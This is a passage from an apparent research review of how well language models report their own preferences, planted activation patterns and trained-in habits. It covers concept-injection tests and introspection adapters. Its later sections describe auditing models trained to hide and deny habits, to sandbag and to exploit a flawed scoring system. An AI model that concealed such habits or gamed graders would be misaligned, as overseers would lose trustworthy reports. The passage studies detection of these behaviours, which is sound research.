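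After 1,000 training steps, Qwen3-32B had a decision performance of 0.82 but a faithfulness of only 0.25. By step 3,000, these had risen to 0.92 and 0.83, so most of the improvement in its reports came after it had learned to choose well. In a single run where the model could reason before answering, its reports were fairly accurate throughout training. The model may therefore have been able to find some of the missing information all along by reasoning first.

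Atkinson and colleagues switched off the trained adapters layer by layer to see what had changed between the two versions. This affected the later version's choices and reports five or six layers earlier than the first version's. They suggest that the preferences had moved to where the model's existing mechanisms for describing things could access them.

A second experiment, on the smaller Qwen3-14B, supports this. Training all 40 layers did not teach the model to report its preferences, but training only the first 10, 15 or 20 made its reports much more accurate. Training only later layers did not help, so the smaller number of trained layers can't explain the improvement.

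The researchers then compared which parts of each adapter mattered for choices and which mattered for reports. They used 32 pairs of adapters, each pair trained on the same character and made up of one accurate reporter and one inaccurate one. The similarity between the choice and report patterns, where 1 means identical, averaged 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones. Reports relied most on layer 38 in both groups, while choices relied most on layer 38 in the accurate group and layer 49 in the inaccurate group.

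The two groups overlapped, so the measure can't reliably classify a single model. Atkinson and colleagues point out that an accurate reporter with a low score might be a "correct confabulator", whose reports are true but do not come from the process they describe. Accuracy without report training was uncommon. Among the Qwen models trained in all layers, only the largest became accurate, and the 4B and 8B models' reports went against their choices. In the Gemma-4 family, some runs of the 31B model succeeded, but accuracy did not appear late as it had in Qwen.

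Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) report a simpler case in *Me, Myself, and π*. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 500 questions so that the first or second word of its response was one of 50 random words. When they then asked it to predict its first or second word, its accuracy rose, although it had never been trained to make such predictions.

This is weak evidence of self-knowledge. The training linked each question to a word, and the test repeated the question while allowing only the 50 words as output. A model could succeed by producing the linked word through learned association, without treating the question as one about itself. Naphade and colleagues could test this by asking what a different model's first word would be. If the model gave the same word, learned association would be the better explanation.

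### Errors around a moving boundary

Reports that follow a moving boundary stay up to date, but they may still be unreliable near its new position. None of these three papers breaks errors down by distance from the boundary.

Guo and colleagues come closest to testing this, because they separate cases where the true report changed from cases where it stayed the same. A small drift mostly changes answers that were already near the boundary, so the changed cases probably include many of these. In the hint task, reports matched current behaviour about 88 per cent of the time and old behaviour 78.5 per cent. If these figures are comparable, reports were wrong in about one in ten unchanged cases and one in five changed cases. We would expect this difference if errors gathered near the boundary. But the labels were also false in every changed case, which could have caused the extra errors.

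The share of changed cases that a model reports correctly doesn't measure the width of the unreliable zone either. Take the earlier calculation, in which a model judges whether *x* is above the boundary from evidence with a noise of 0.5, and suppose training moves the boundary up from 0:

| | Changed cases reported correctly | Width of unreliable zone |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary moves by 0.3, cut-off stays at 0 | 38% | 1.28 |
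| Boundary and cut-off both move by 0.3 | 62% | 1.28 |
| Both move by 0.3 and the noise halves | 72% | 0.64 |
| Both move by 0.6, noise unchanged | 72% | 1.28 |

The last two rows have the same score, although the zone narrowed in only one of them. A result such as 79 per cent is good evidence that the reports followed the behaviour, but either precise reports or a large shift could produce it.

Guo and colleagues could measure the zone's width with data similar to what they already collect. For each question, they could record how far ahead the leading option was with and without the hint, then plot the share of false reports against the smaller of the two leads. If coupling narrows the zone, false reports should occur at leads closer to zero than in a model trained without the penalty.

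In the experiment with fictitious characters, one natural boundary is a weight of zero, where an attribute stops counting in an object's favour and starts counting against it. Reporting the wrong sign for a weight near zero barely lowers the correlation between reported and true weights. If the true weights are 100, −60, 5, 30 and −80, and the model reports −5 instead of 5 but gets the others right, the correlation is still 0.998.

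### Is a shared computation a constitutive link?

Critics of Williamson's argument believe that a state and the belief about it may be connected by their nature, so that the belief cannot outlast the state. A computation that produces both a model's answers and its self-reports might seem to be such a connection, and it would at least mean that their agreement is not accidental.

But even the link that Berker describes requires more than this, because it rules out false beliefs in anyone who has done everything they can to decide. The reports that Guo and colleagues studied were sometimes false. These errors don't strictly rule out such a link, because the models had to report without reasoning first and so had not done everything they could. But the patching results don't establish one either, because a correlation of 0.89 shows only that interventions tend to move answers and reports together.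 The two could still diverge in close cases.

Weatherson distinguishes beliefs that are partly made of a feeling from judgements that describe it. A belief of the form "I feel *this*", where "this" is the feeling itself, could not exist without the feeling. A belief that applies a description such as "cold" could, because the description might not fit, and Weatherson accepts that such a belief has no special protection from error. The models' reports are descriptions of this kind, so a model can output "noise: −50" whatever weight it gives to noise.

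Reports about how a model would answer without a cue are even further from a constitutive link. If the model is reading a question with a hint, its answer to the question without the hint belongs to a different run, so the report can't be the same event as the answer it describes.

A shared computation could still narrow the margin for error. If a typing error disturbs the model's processing before the paths to the answer and the report separate, it will push both in the same direction, and they may still agree. Only disturbances after that point can make them disagree. If the two paths share three quarters of the variance in a report's noise, the standard deviation of the noise that can cause disagreement falls from 0.5 to 0.25, and the unreliable zone halves in width. The zone would disappear only if the paths shared all of the noise and the report switched at exactly the same point as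 the answer.

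## Does training make models better at reporting their internal states?

Researchers can check a self-prediction against the model's actual answer, but they can't confirm a report about an internal state from any single output. They therefore study states they can check in other ways. They estimate the state from many of the model's choices, insert it into the model's activations, or train a habit into the model before asking about it.

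### How heavily a feature counts

Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on the choices of 100 fictitious characters with random preference weights, a design that Atkinson and colleagues later adapted. One character, Macbeth, always chose between flats. The models trained on 50 choices for each character. The researchers then used 5,000 new choices by the models to infer the weights they had learned, and asked the models to state those weights.

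The stated weights already had a moderate correlation with the inferred ones. The original models, which had not trained on the characters' choices, stated weights with almost no correlation (0.10 and −0.01), so common sense about flats can't explain the result. The researchers then fine-tuned the models to state the weights of half of the characters and tested them on the other half. They also tested 100 new characters, such as Jean Valjean choosing a cereal, whose choices the models had never trained on:

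| Correlation between stated and inferred weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Trained-in weights | 0.54 → 0.74 | 0.50 → 0.75 |
| Weights for new characters | 0.46 → 0.71 | 0.40 → 0.70 |

For comparison, the highest correlation that researchers have found in people is about 0.80.

A higher correlation on a graded quantity is better evidence of narrowing than a higher share of correct "yes" reports. A moved cut-off can't raise a correlation by shifting every stated weight equally. Suppose that each stated weight reflects the true weight plus random noise. If *s* is the spread of the true weights and *r* the correlation, the spread of the noise is:

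Noise = *s* × √(1 − *r*²) / *r*

Weights spread evenly from −100 to 100 have an *s* of about 58. With that value, training would reduce GPT-4o's noise from 90 to 52. Before training, the model would report the wrong sign 13 per cent of the time even for a weight of 100, so its error rate would exceed 10 per cent across the whole scale. After training, its error rate would exceed 10 per cent only for weights between −67 and 67, which is two thirds of the scale.

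This calculation treats every error as noise. If training mainly cleared up a misunderstanding, such as one about what a negative weight means, the correlation would rise even if the model had no better evidence about weights near zero. The weights may also have drifted during the report training. Plunkett and colleagues estimated the weights for the new characters from choices made before that training and assumed it left them unchanged.

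Even if training did narrow the error margins, that would not show that the model inspects its own decision-making. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that training a model to choose as Macbeth does may also dispose it to state Macbeth's weights. The model would then retrieve a stored description of itself. In *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, Morris and Plunkett (2025) warn about this kind of shortcut, in which an intervention produces both a state and an accurate report of it, but the report doesn't depend on the state.

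The new characters reduce this worry, because no fine-tuning taught the models those weights. But a model could draw both its choices and its stated weights from its idea of Jean Valjean's tastes, in which case accurate reports might reflect knowledge about Valjean rather than about the model's own internal states. An experimenter could test whether the reports are tied to the process behind the choices by altering the activations that determine a choice and checking whether the stated weight changes too.

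### Detecting a planted pattern

*Concept injection* removes most of the doubt about the model's true internal state, because the experimenter creates that state. The experimenter records the model's activations while it reads about a concept, such as bread, and subtracts its average activations for unrelated words. The difference is a pattern that represents the concept. The experimenter then adds this pattern to the model's activations in another conversation, which introduces the concept without changing the text. A number called the strength sets how much of the pattern to add.

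*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* provides a baseline for models not trained to report their internal states. Under the best conditions, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the planted concept about 20 per cent of the time. Opus 4.1 reached 42 per cent in a similar test that asked whether it was experiencing anything unusual. Detection failed when the researchers planted the pattern too early or too late in the network. In one successful case, Opus 4.1 reported a pattern for "all caps" before the pattern had affected its output, so it can't have inferred the answer from its own words.

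A model may also carry a signal that it does not report. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) planted concepts in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the model reported them 0.3 per cent of the time. When the prompt included a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, detection rose to 39.9 per cent, while false alarms rose by 0.6 percentage points. If false alarms started near zero, both results fit the same sensitivity (a d′ of about 2.3). The prompt may therefore have mainly lowered the model's threshold for reporting, although it also made the model's guesses about the concept more informative.

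Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, trained seven open models to detect planted patterns. They used 500 concepts for training and 121 others for testing. The results for four of the models show the range:

| | Detected before training | Detected after training | Concept named after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9% | 95.5% | 71.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0% | 90.8% | 78.2% |
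| Llama 3 70B | 1.7% | 86.9% | 68.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.1% | 43.3% | 29.1% |

None of the trained models raised a false alarm on unaltered inputs, so training did not simply make them say "yes" more often. (With 125 such trials, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 2.4 per cent.)

It is harder to tell whether training gave the models better evidence or only lowered their cut-off. A lower cut-off alone could explain Qwen2.5-32B's result only if the untrained model had a hidden d′ of at least 3.7, well above the 2.3 for the model that Pearson-Vogel and colleagues studied. Training therefore probably improved the evidence behind the reports too, but the comparison is rough because the two tests planted patterns differently.

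Before training, Gemma detected none of the patterns, even at a strength of 8. After training, it detected none at a strength of 0.5, 56 per cent at 1 and 94 per cent at 2. Training therefore greatly lowered the minimum strength at which the model reports a pattern. It is impossible to tell whether the detection curve also became steeper, because the untrained curve was flat at zero.

Fonseca Rivera and Africa explain the shape of the curve with a formula from signal detection theory:

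Share detected = Φ(*k* × strength − *c*)

Φ gives the share of the bell curve below a given position, and *c* is the cut-off. The slope *k* is how far one unit of strength moves the activations, relative to their ordinary variation between prompts. A strength of zero gives the false-alarm rate, Φ(−*c*).

Gemma's results at strengths 1 and 2 fit a *k* of 1.40 and a *c* of 1.25. These values predict 29 per cent detection at a strength of 0.5 and false alarms on 11 per cent of unaltered inputs, but the model had neither. Differences in the patterns' lengths may explain the mismatch. The strength multiplies each pattern at its original length, so a strength of 1 plants more of some concepts than of others. The combined curve could then be much flatter at the top than the curve for any single concept.

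Experimenters could still measure how the slope changes. Fonseca Rivera and Africa multiplied the adapter's changes by 0.7 or 0.5 to get partly trained versions of Gemma, which detected 77 and 43 per cent of the patterns, respectively. Neither version's curve would be flat, so a tester could compare their slopes for each concept.

### What the trained report means

The training also taught the models what counts as an injection. In some training examples, the experimenters added random noise of the same magnitude as a concept pattern and paired it with answers such as "My activation space appears normal." Trained Gemma denied any injection in 94 per cent of such cases. The scoring counts these denials as correct, although the noise altered the activations about as much as the concept patterns did.

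The models learned to recognise a family of directions. Fonseca Rivera and Africa computed concept patterns in several other ways and compared their directions with those of the training patterns, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. The models detected patterns that scored above about 0.7 at rates of 89 to 96 per cent, and those below 0.3 at rates of at most 9 per cent. A trained model's "no" therefore doesn't show whether it has been tampered with in an unfamiliar way. Training seems to have narrowed the error margin in familiar directions and changed little elsewhere, since the untrained model detected no patterns at all.

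In one variant, training moved only the cut-off. When the researchers trained Gemma on patterns planted a quarter of the way through its layers, it reported a planted pattern in every trial, including those without one. When they planted the pattern in the later layers and varied the word at which they planted it, false alarms stayed between 4 and 6 per cent.

The training that produced these gains also greatly changed the models' other behaviour. Gemma's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 73.9 to 51.1 per cent, and its score on school mathematics fell from 82.8 to 13.0. Running the adapter at 90 per cent strength kept detection high and raised these scores to 58.0 and 33.2. With no pattern planted, Qwen2.5-32B complied with 23 per cent of harmful requests after training, up from 1 per cent. Detecting a pattern didn't help the models resist it. Patterns for wrong answers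 misled Gemma 39.6 per cent of the time after training, up from 14.1 per cent.

### Finding the altered sentence

Asking "Do you detect an injected thought?" has a weakness that Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026), in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, demonstrated in the untrained Llama-3.1-8B. Planting a pattern made "Yes" more probable, but it did the same when the question was whether the Moon is made of green cheese. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two increases had a correlation of 0.999 and were almost equal in size. (The paper's appendix reads these figures as evidence of real detection, but they support the main text's conclusion that the model was merely biased towards "Yes".)

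The same check would be useful for trained detectors. Fonseca Rivera and Africa found that a planted pattern for anger, once it reached Gemma's last layer, strongly favoured the word "Yes" and suppressed "No". If it did so regardless of the question, the trained model would also answer "Yes" to unrelated questions whose correct answer is "No".

Hahami and colleagues avoided the bias by asking which of ten sentences contained the pattern. A general preference for "Yes" can't help with this, and chance is 10 per cent. They trained an adapter on the correct sentence numbers, planting patterns at randomly chosen layers. The table gives accuracy averaged over many layers and strengths. To make the averages easier to interpret, the last column supposes that a model is either always right or at chance in each combination of layer and strength:

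| | Before training | After training | Implied share of combinations always right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 9.6% | 60.6% | 0% → 56% |
| Llama 3B | 14.4% | 34.7% | 5% → 27% |
| Llama 8B | 16.8% | 28.3% | 8% → 20% |

The two larger models already reached 100 per cent in their best combination, so training mainly let them find the sentence under more conditions. Hahami and colleagues don't break the averages down by strength, so it is unclear whether training made weaker patterns detectable. The test also begins the model's answer with "Yes, I detect an injected thought", so the model can't say that nothing is there and the test can't measure a false-alarm rate.

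Hahami and colleagues report that the skill transferred to judging which of two sentences contained the stronger pattern, citing a rise in the smallest model's average accuracy from 30.2 to 52.2 per cent. Guessing would give 50 per cent, so the model went from usually choosing the weaker pattern to performing at about chance. In its best combination, though, accuracy rose from 49.9 to 100 per cent, so there was some transfer under particular conditions.

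Locating a pattern may also be an easy task. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, trained a linear probe to find the altered one of nine sentences from the activations of OLMo 3 32B, a model whose developers published copies from throughout its training. Chance is 11.1 per cent:

| | Probe | Model's own answer |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights, before any training | 37.2% | – |
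| After 8.4 billion tokens of text | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Released base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

Even a network with random weights contains some information about where the pattern was. Between the last two rows, the model's own answers improved by 78 points while the probe improved by less than 1, so the information available to a simple reader of the model's activations barely changed. Training like that used by Hahami and colleagues may likewise connect existing information to the right number. That can make reports more accurate, but it gives little reason to expect better reports about anything else.

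The result also depended heavily on the layer at which the pattern was inserted. When Rubin and colleagues inserted it at layer 6 instead of layer 0, the released model's accuracy fell from 89.6 to 37.7 per cent. Researchers who changed the layer between tests could mistake this difference for an effect of training.

### Something injected or something odd?

A model that says "I detect an injected thought" might be responding to anything unusual in its internal state. In standard tests, that state is unusual in exactly the trials where researchers have injected a pattern, so accuracy can't show whether the model detects injections specifically or any unusual state. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, added trials in which only the wording of the prompt pushed the model towards a concept. Four open models often reported these as injections, even when the instructions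 explained the difference.

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found that detecting a pattern is also separate from knowing what it contains. They planted 821 concepts in two of the largest open models, without training them for the task:

| | Highest detection rate at any layer | Highest rate of correct naming |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 53.9% | 13.9% |
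| Llama 3.1 405B | 31.7% | 12.9% |

When Qwen named the wrong concept, its answer was "apple" 74.8 per cent of the time. If it could partly interpret the pattern, more of its mistakes would be related to the right answer, such as "cake" for "bread". Lederman and Mahowald argue that the models detect a disturbance and then guess its content, helped by the planted concept's tendency to influence what they write. Mentioning the concept by name earlier in the conversation improved naming more than detection, which supports this view.

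They defend the detection itself, within limits. Neither model raised a false alarm in its trials without an injected pattern, 30 for one model and 50 for the other. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to claim that another model had received an injection as to claim that it had received one itself, which suggests a bias towards "yes". At other layers it claimed more injections in itself than in the other model. Even there, at one layer and strength, in 29 per cent of trials it said that it felt as though it had hands. None of these false claims was as common as its reports of an injected thought at the same layers, so some detection remained.

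In *LLM Introspection*, Shiller (2026) reviewed a year of such experiments and repeated them on a wide range of models. He calls the results "fairly messy" and concludes that other factors can explain much of the apparent introspection. He places the burden of proof on researchers with access to the most promising models, since only those models' developers can examine them.

These criticisms mainly concern untrained models, and some apply to trained models more than others. Untrained models failed to name concepts, but Qwen2.5-32B named 71.2 per cent of them after training. In another test, researchers named one concept in the prompt but planted a different one, and trained Gemma identified the planted concept 89 per cent of the time. Misleading text still caused errors, as this rate fell to 70 per cent when the surrounding text also discussed the wrong concept.

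Trained detectors also don't flag every unusual state, since they don't respond to noise or unfamiliar directions. But a prompt about bread might push the activations in the same direction as an injected bread pattern, which could make a detector tuned to that direction especially prone to false alarms. Fonseca Rivera and Africa always paired misleading text with a real injection, so their tests don't measure how often such prompts cause false alarms. Measuring that would require trials with misleading text and no injection, like those of Singh and colleagues.

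Singh and colleagues also argue that introspection in the strong sense requires a model to represent its own representations, and that accuracy can't establish this. For example, a simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size could be very reliable. This objection affects whether to call the ability introspection, but it doesn't change the error rates.

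### Describing trained-in habits

Developers may care more about habits a model has picked up in training than about planted patterns. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) made about 600 altered copies of Llama-3.3-70B, each with a known habit, such as mentioning tidal pools or always choosing the cheapest home. They then trained a single adapter across these copies that would make any copy describe its habit when switched on. In a further stage of training, they rewarded accurate descriptions over false ones.

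The developer can switch the adapter on only when questioning the model, which avoids the kind of drift that damaged Gemma's mathematics. With the adapter on, the model also describes habits that the adapter didn't create, so its answers are less likely to be memorised.

The main test was AuditBench, a set of 56 models that have hidden habits and were trained to deny them. Shenoy and colleagues gave an automated investigator the adapter and ten guesses for each model. With the adapter, the investigator found the habit 59 per cent of the time, compared with 53 per cent with the next-best tool. The adapter described 50 of the 56 models correctly at least once.

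The adapter also did better than direct questioning on a model trained to exploit a flawed scoring system. Over 100 questions, that model described 16 of its 52 known habits with the adapter and 2 without it. It never mentioned its hidden aim of pleasing the scoring system, which lay behind those habits. For nine models trained to answer harmful requests in code, a program summarised the adapter's descriptions into five guesses. These included the true habit 57.8 per cent of the time, though the descriptions never mentioned the codes.

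Besides missing habits, the adapter often describes habits that a model doesn't have. Shenoy and colleagues name a high rate of false reports as a limitation, especially when they apply the adapter to the original, unaltered model. The adapter produced claims of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, in 33.0 per cent of responses from two sandbagging models and in 15.8 per cent of responses from models with other bad habits.

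For a single response, this corresponds to a d′ of only about 0.56. If one model in ten were a sandbagger, about 81 per cent of such claims would be false. Averaging many responses could help, but two sandbagging models are too few to show how much the rate varies between models. Most of the claims also got the details wrong and copied the form of the training examples, for instance by describing a password the model did not use.

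The mix of training examples seems to move the adapter's threshold for reporting bad habits. When Shenoy and colleagues added copies with harmless habits, the average rate of correct reports about one group of bad habits fell from 40.5 to 25.6 per cent. They suggest that so many harmless examples biased the adapter against describing harm. Such an adapter might also falsely report bad habits less often, so a fair comparison needs both rates, which yes-or-no questions about particular habits would provide. In a separate experiment that included such questions in the training, accuracy on them exceeded 90 per cent.

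The adapter seems to draw on information that was already in the models. In Qwen3-14B, adding one fixed pattern at a single layer made correct descriptions 2.38 times as common as they were without an adapter. Such a small change has little room to store facts about hundreds of habits, but it could help the model express what its activations already contain, much as OLMo's reports caught up with the probe.

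The adapter described recent changes better than old habits. Shenoy and colleagues trained two habits from AuditBench into the model either before or after training the adapter. With the adapter, the models reported the habits in 22 and 26 per cent of responses when the habits were added after the adapter's training, but in only 8 and 10 per cent when they were added before. Without the adapter, the models never reported them. An adapter may therefore work well for checking a new fine-tuned version but miss faults that the original model already had.

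These figures don't measure the width of an unreliable zone, although habits vary by degree. In one group of copies, only 6 to 15 per cent of the training examples showed the habit. Shenoy and colleagues could plot how often the adapter reports each copy's habit against how often the copy displays it. A better adapter would report rarer habits without producing more false reports.

### Could an outsider report the same?

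A model can report its internal states accurately without privileged access to them. Singh and colleagues tested this by having models predict labels computed from their own activations. A simple classifier given only the input words, before any layer had processed them, matched or beat the models. When the researchers made the labels unrelated to the content of the input, the models did little better than they would have by always guessing the most common label.

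Planting a pattern rules out this explanation, because the text stays the same. The explanation is also unlikely for the weights that Plunkett and colleagues trained into their models, because those weights were drawn at random. It is more plausible for the reports about new characters. A reader who knows *Les Misérables* could guess something about Jean Valjean's tastes, and fine-tuning might teach a model to state such guesses more consistently. A cross-test like Binder and colleagues' could check this by having each of the two trained models state the weights behind the other's choices.

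Researchers disagree about how well informed the outsider should be. Binder and colleagues count a report as introspective only if a stronger model could not give it even after seeing all of the first model's training data. By that standard, reports of the trained-in weights are a weak case of introspection, because anyone with the 50 training choices for each character could estimate the weights. Song, Lederman and colleagues, in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, instead require a model's way of learning about its states to be more reliable than any method a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less.

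Models can count as introspective under looser definitions but not under this one, as Song and colleagues show with models that reason about their own temperature, the setting that controls how random their outputs are. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) tested 21 open models that had not been trained to report on their internal states. A model's answers to questions about grammar predicted its own probabilities for sentences no better than they predicted a very similar model's probabilities.

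Whether a model has special access to a planted pattern depends on which observer it is compared with. Someone who reads only the conversation can't know that the pattern is there, so a correct report shows access that this observer lacks. But an observer who can read the activations can train a probe, and in OLMo the probe outperformed the model's own report. Rubin and colleagues add that a correct answer doesn't show that the model uses the same trace as the probe. They cite Tang and colleagues, who found that accurate reports relied on a correlated signal instead of the one the model was supposed to report, and that training on deliberate interventions reduced this reliance.

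Shenoy and colleagues do not claim that their adapter produces introspection in the strict sense. Their comparison with other auditing tools measures whether it helps an outsider. The adapter beat the next-best tool by a modest 6 points, and the best tool that reads the model's activations directly by 15 points.
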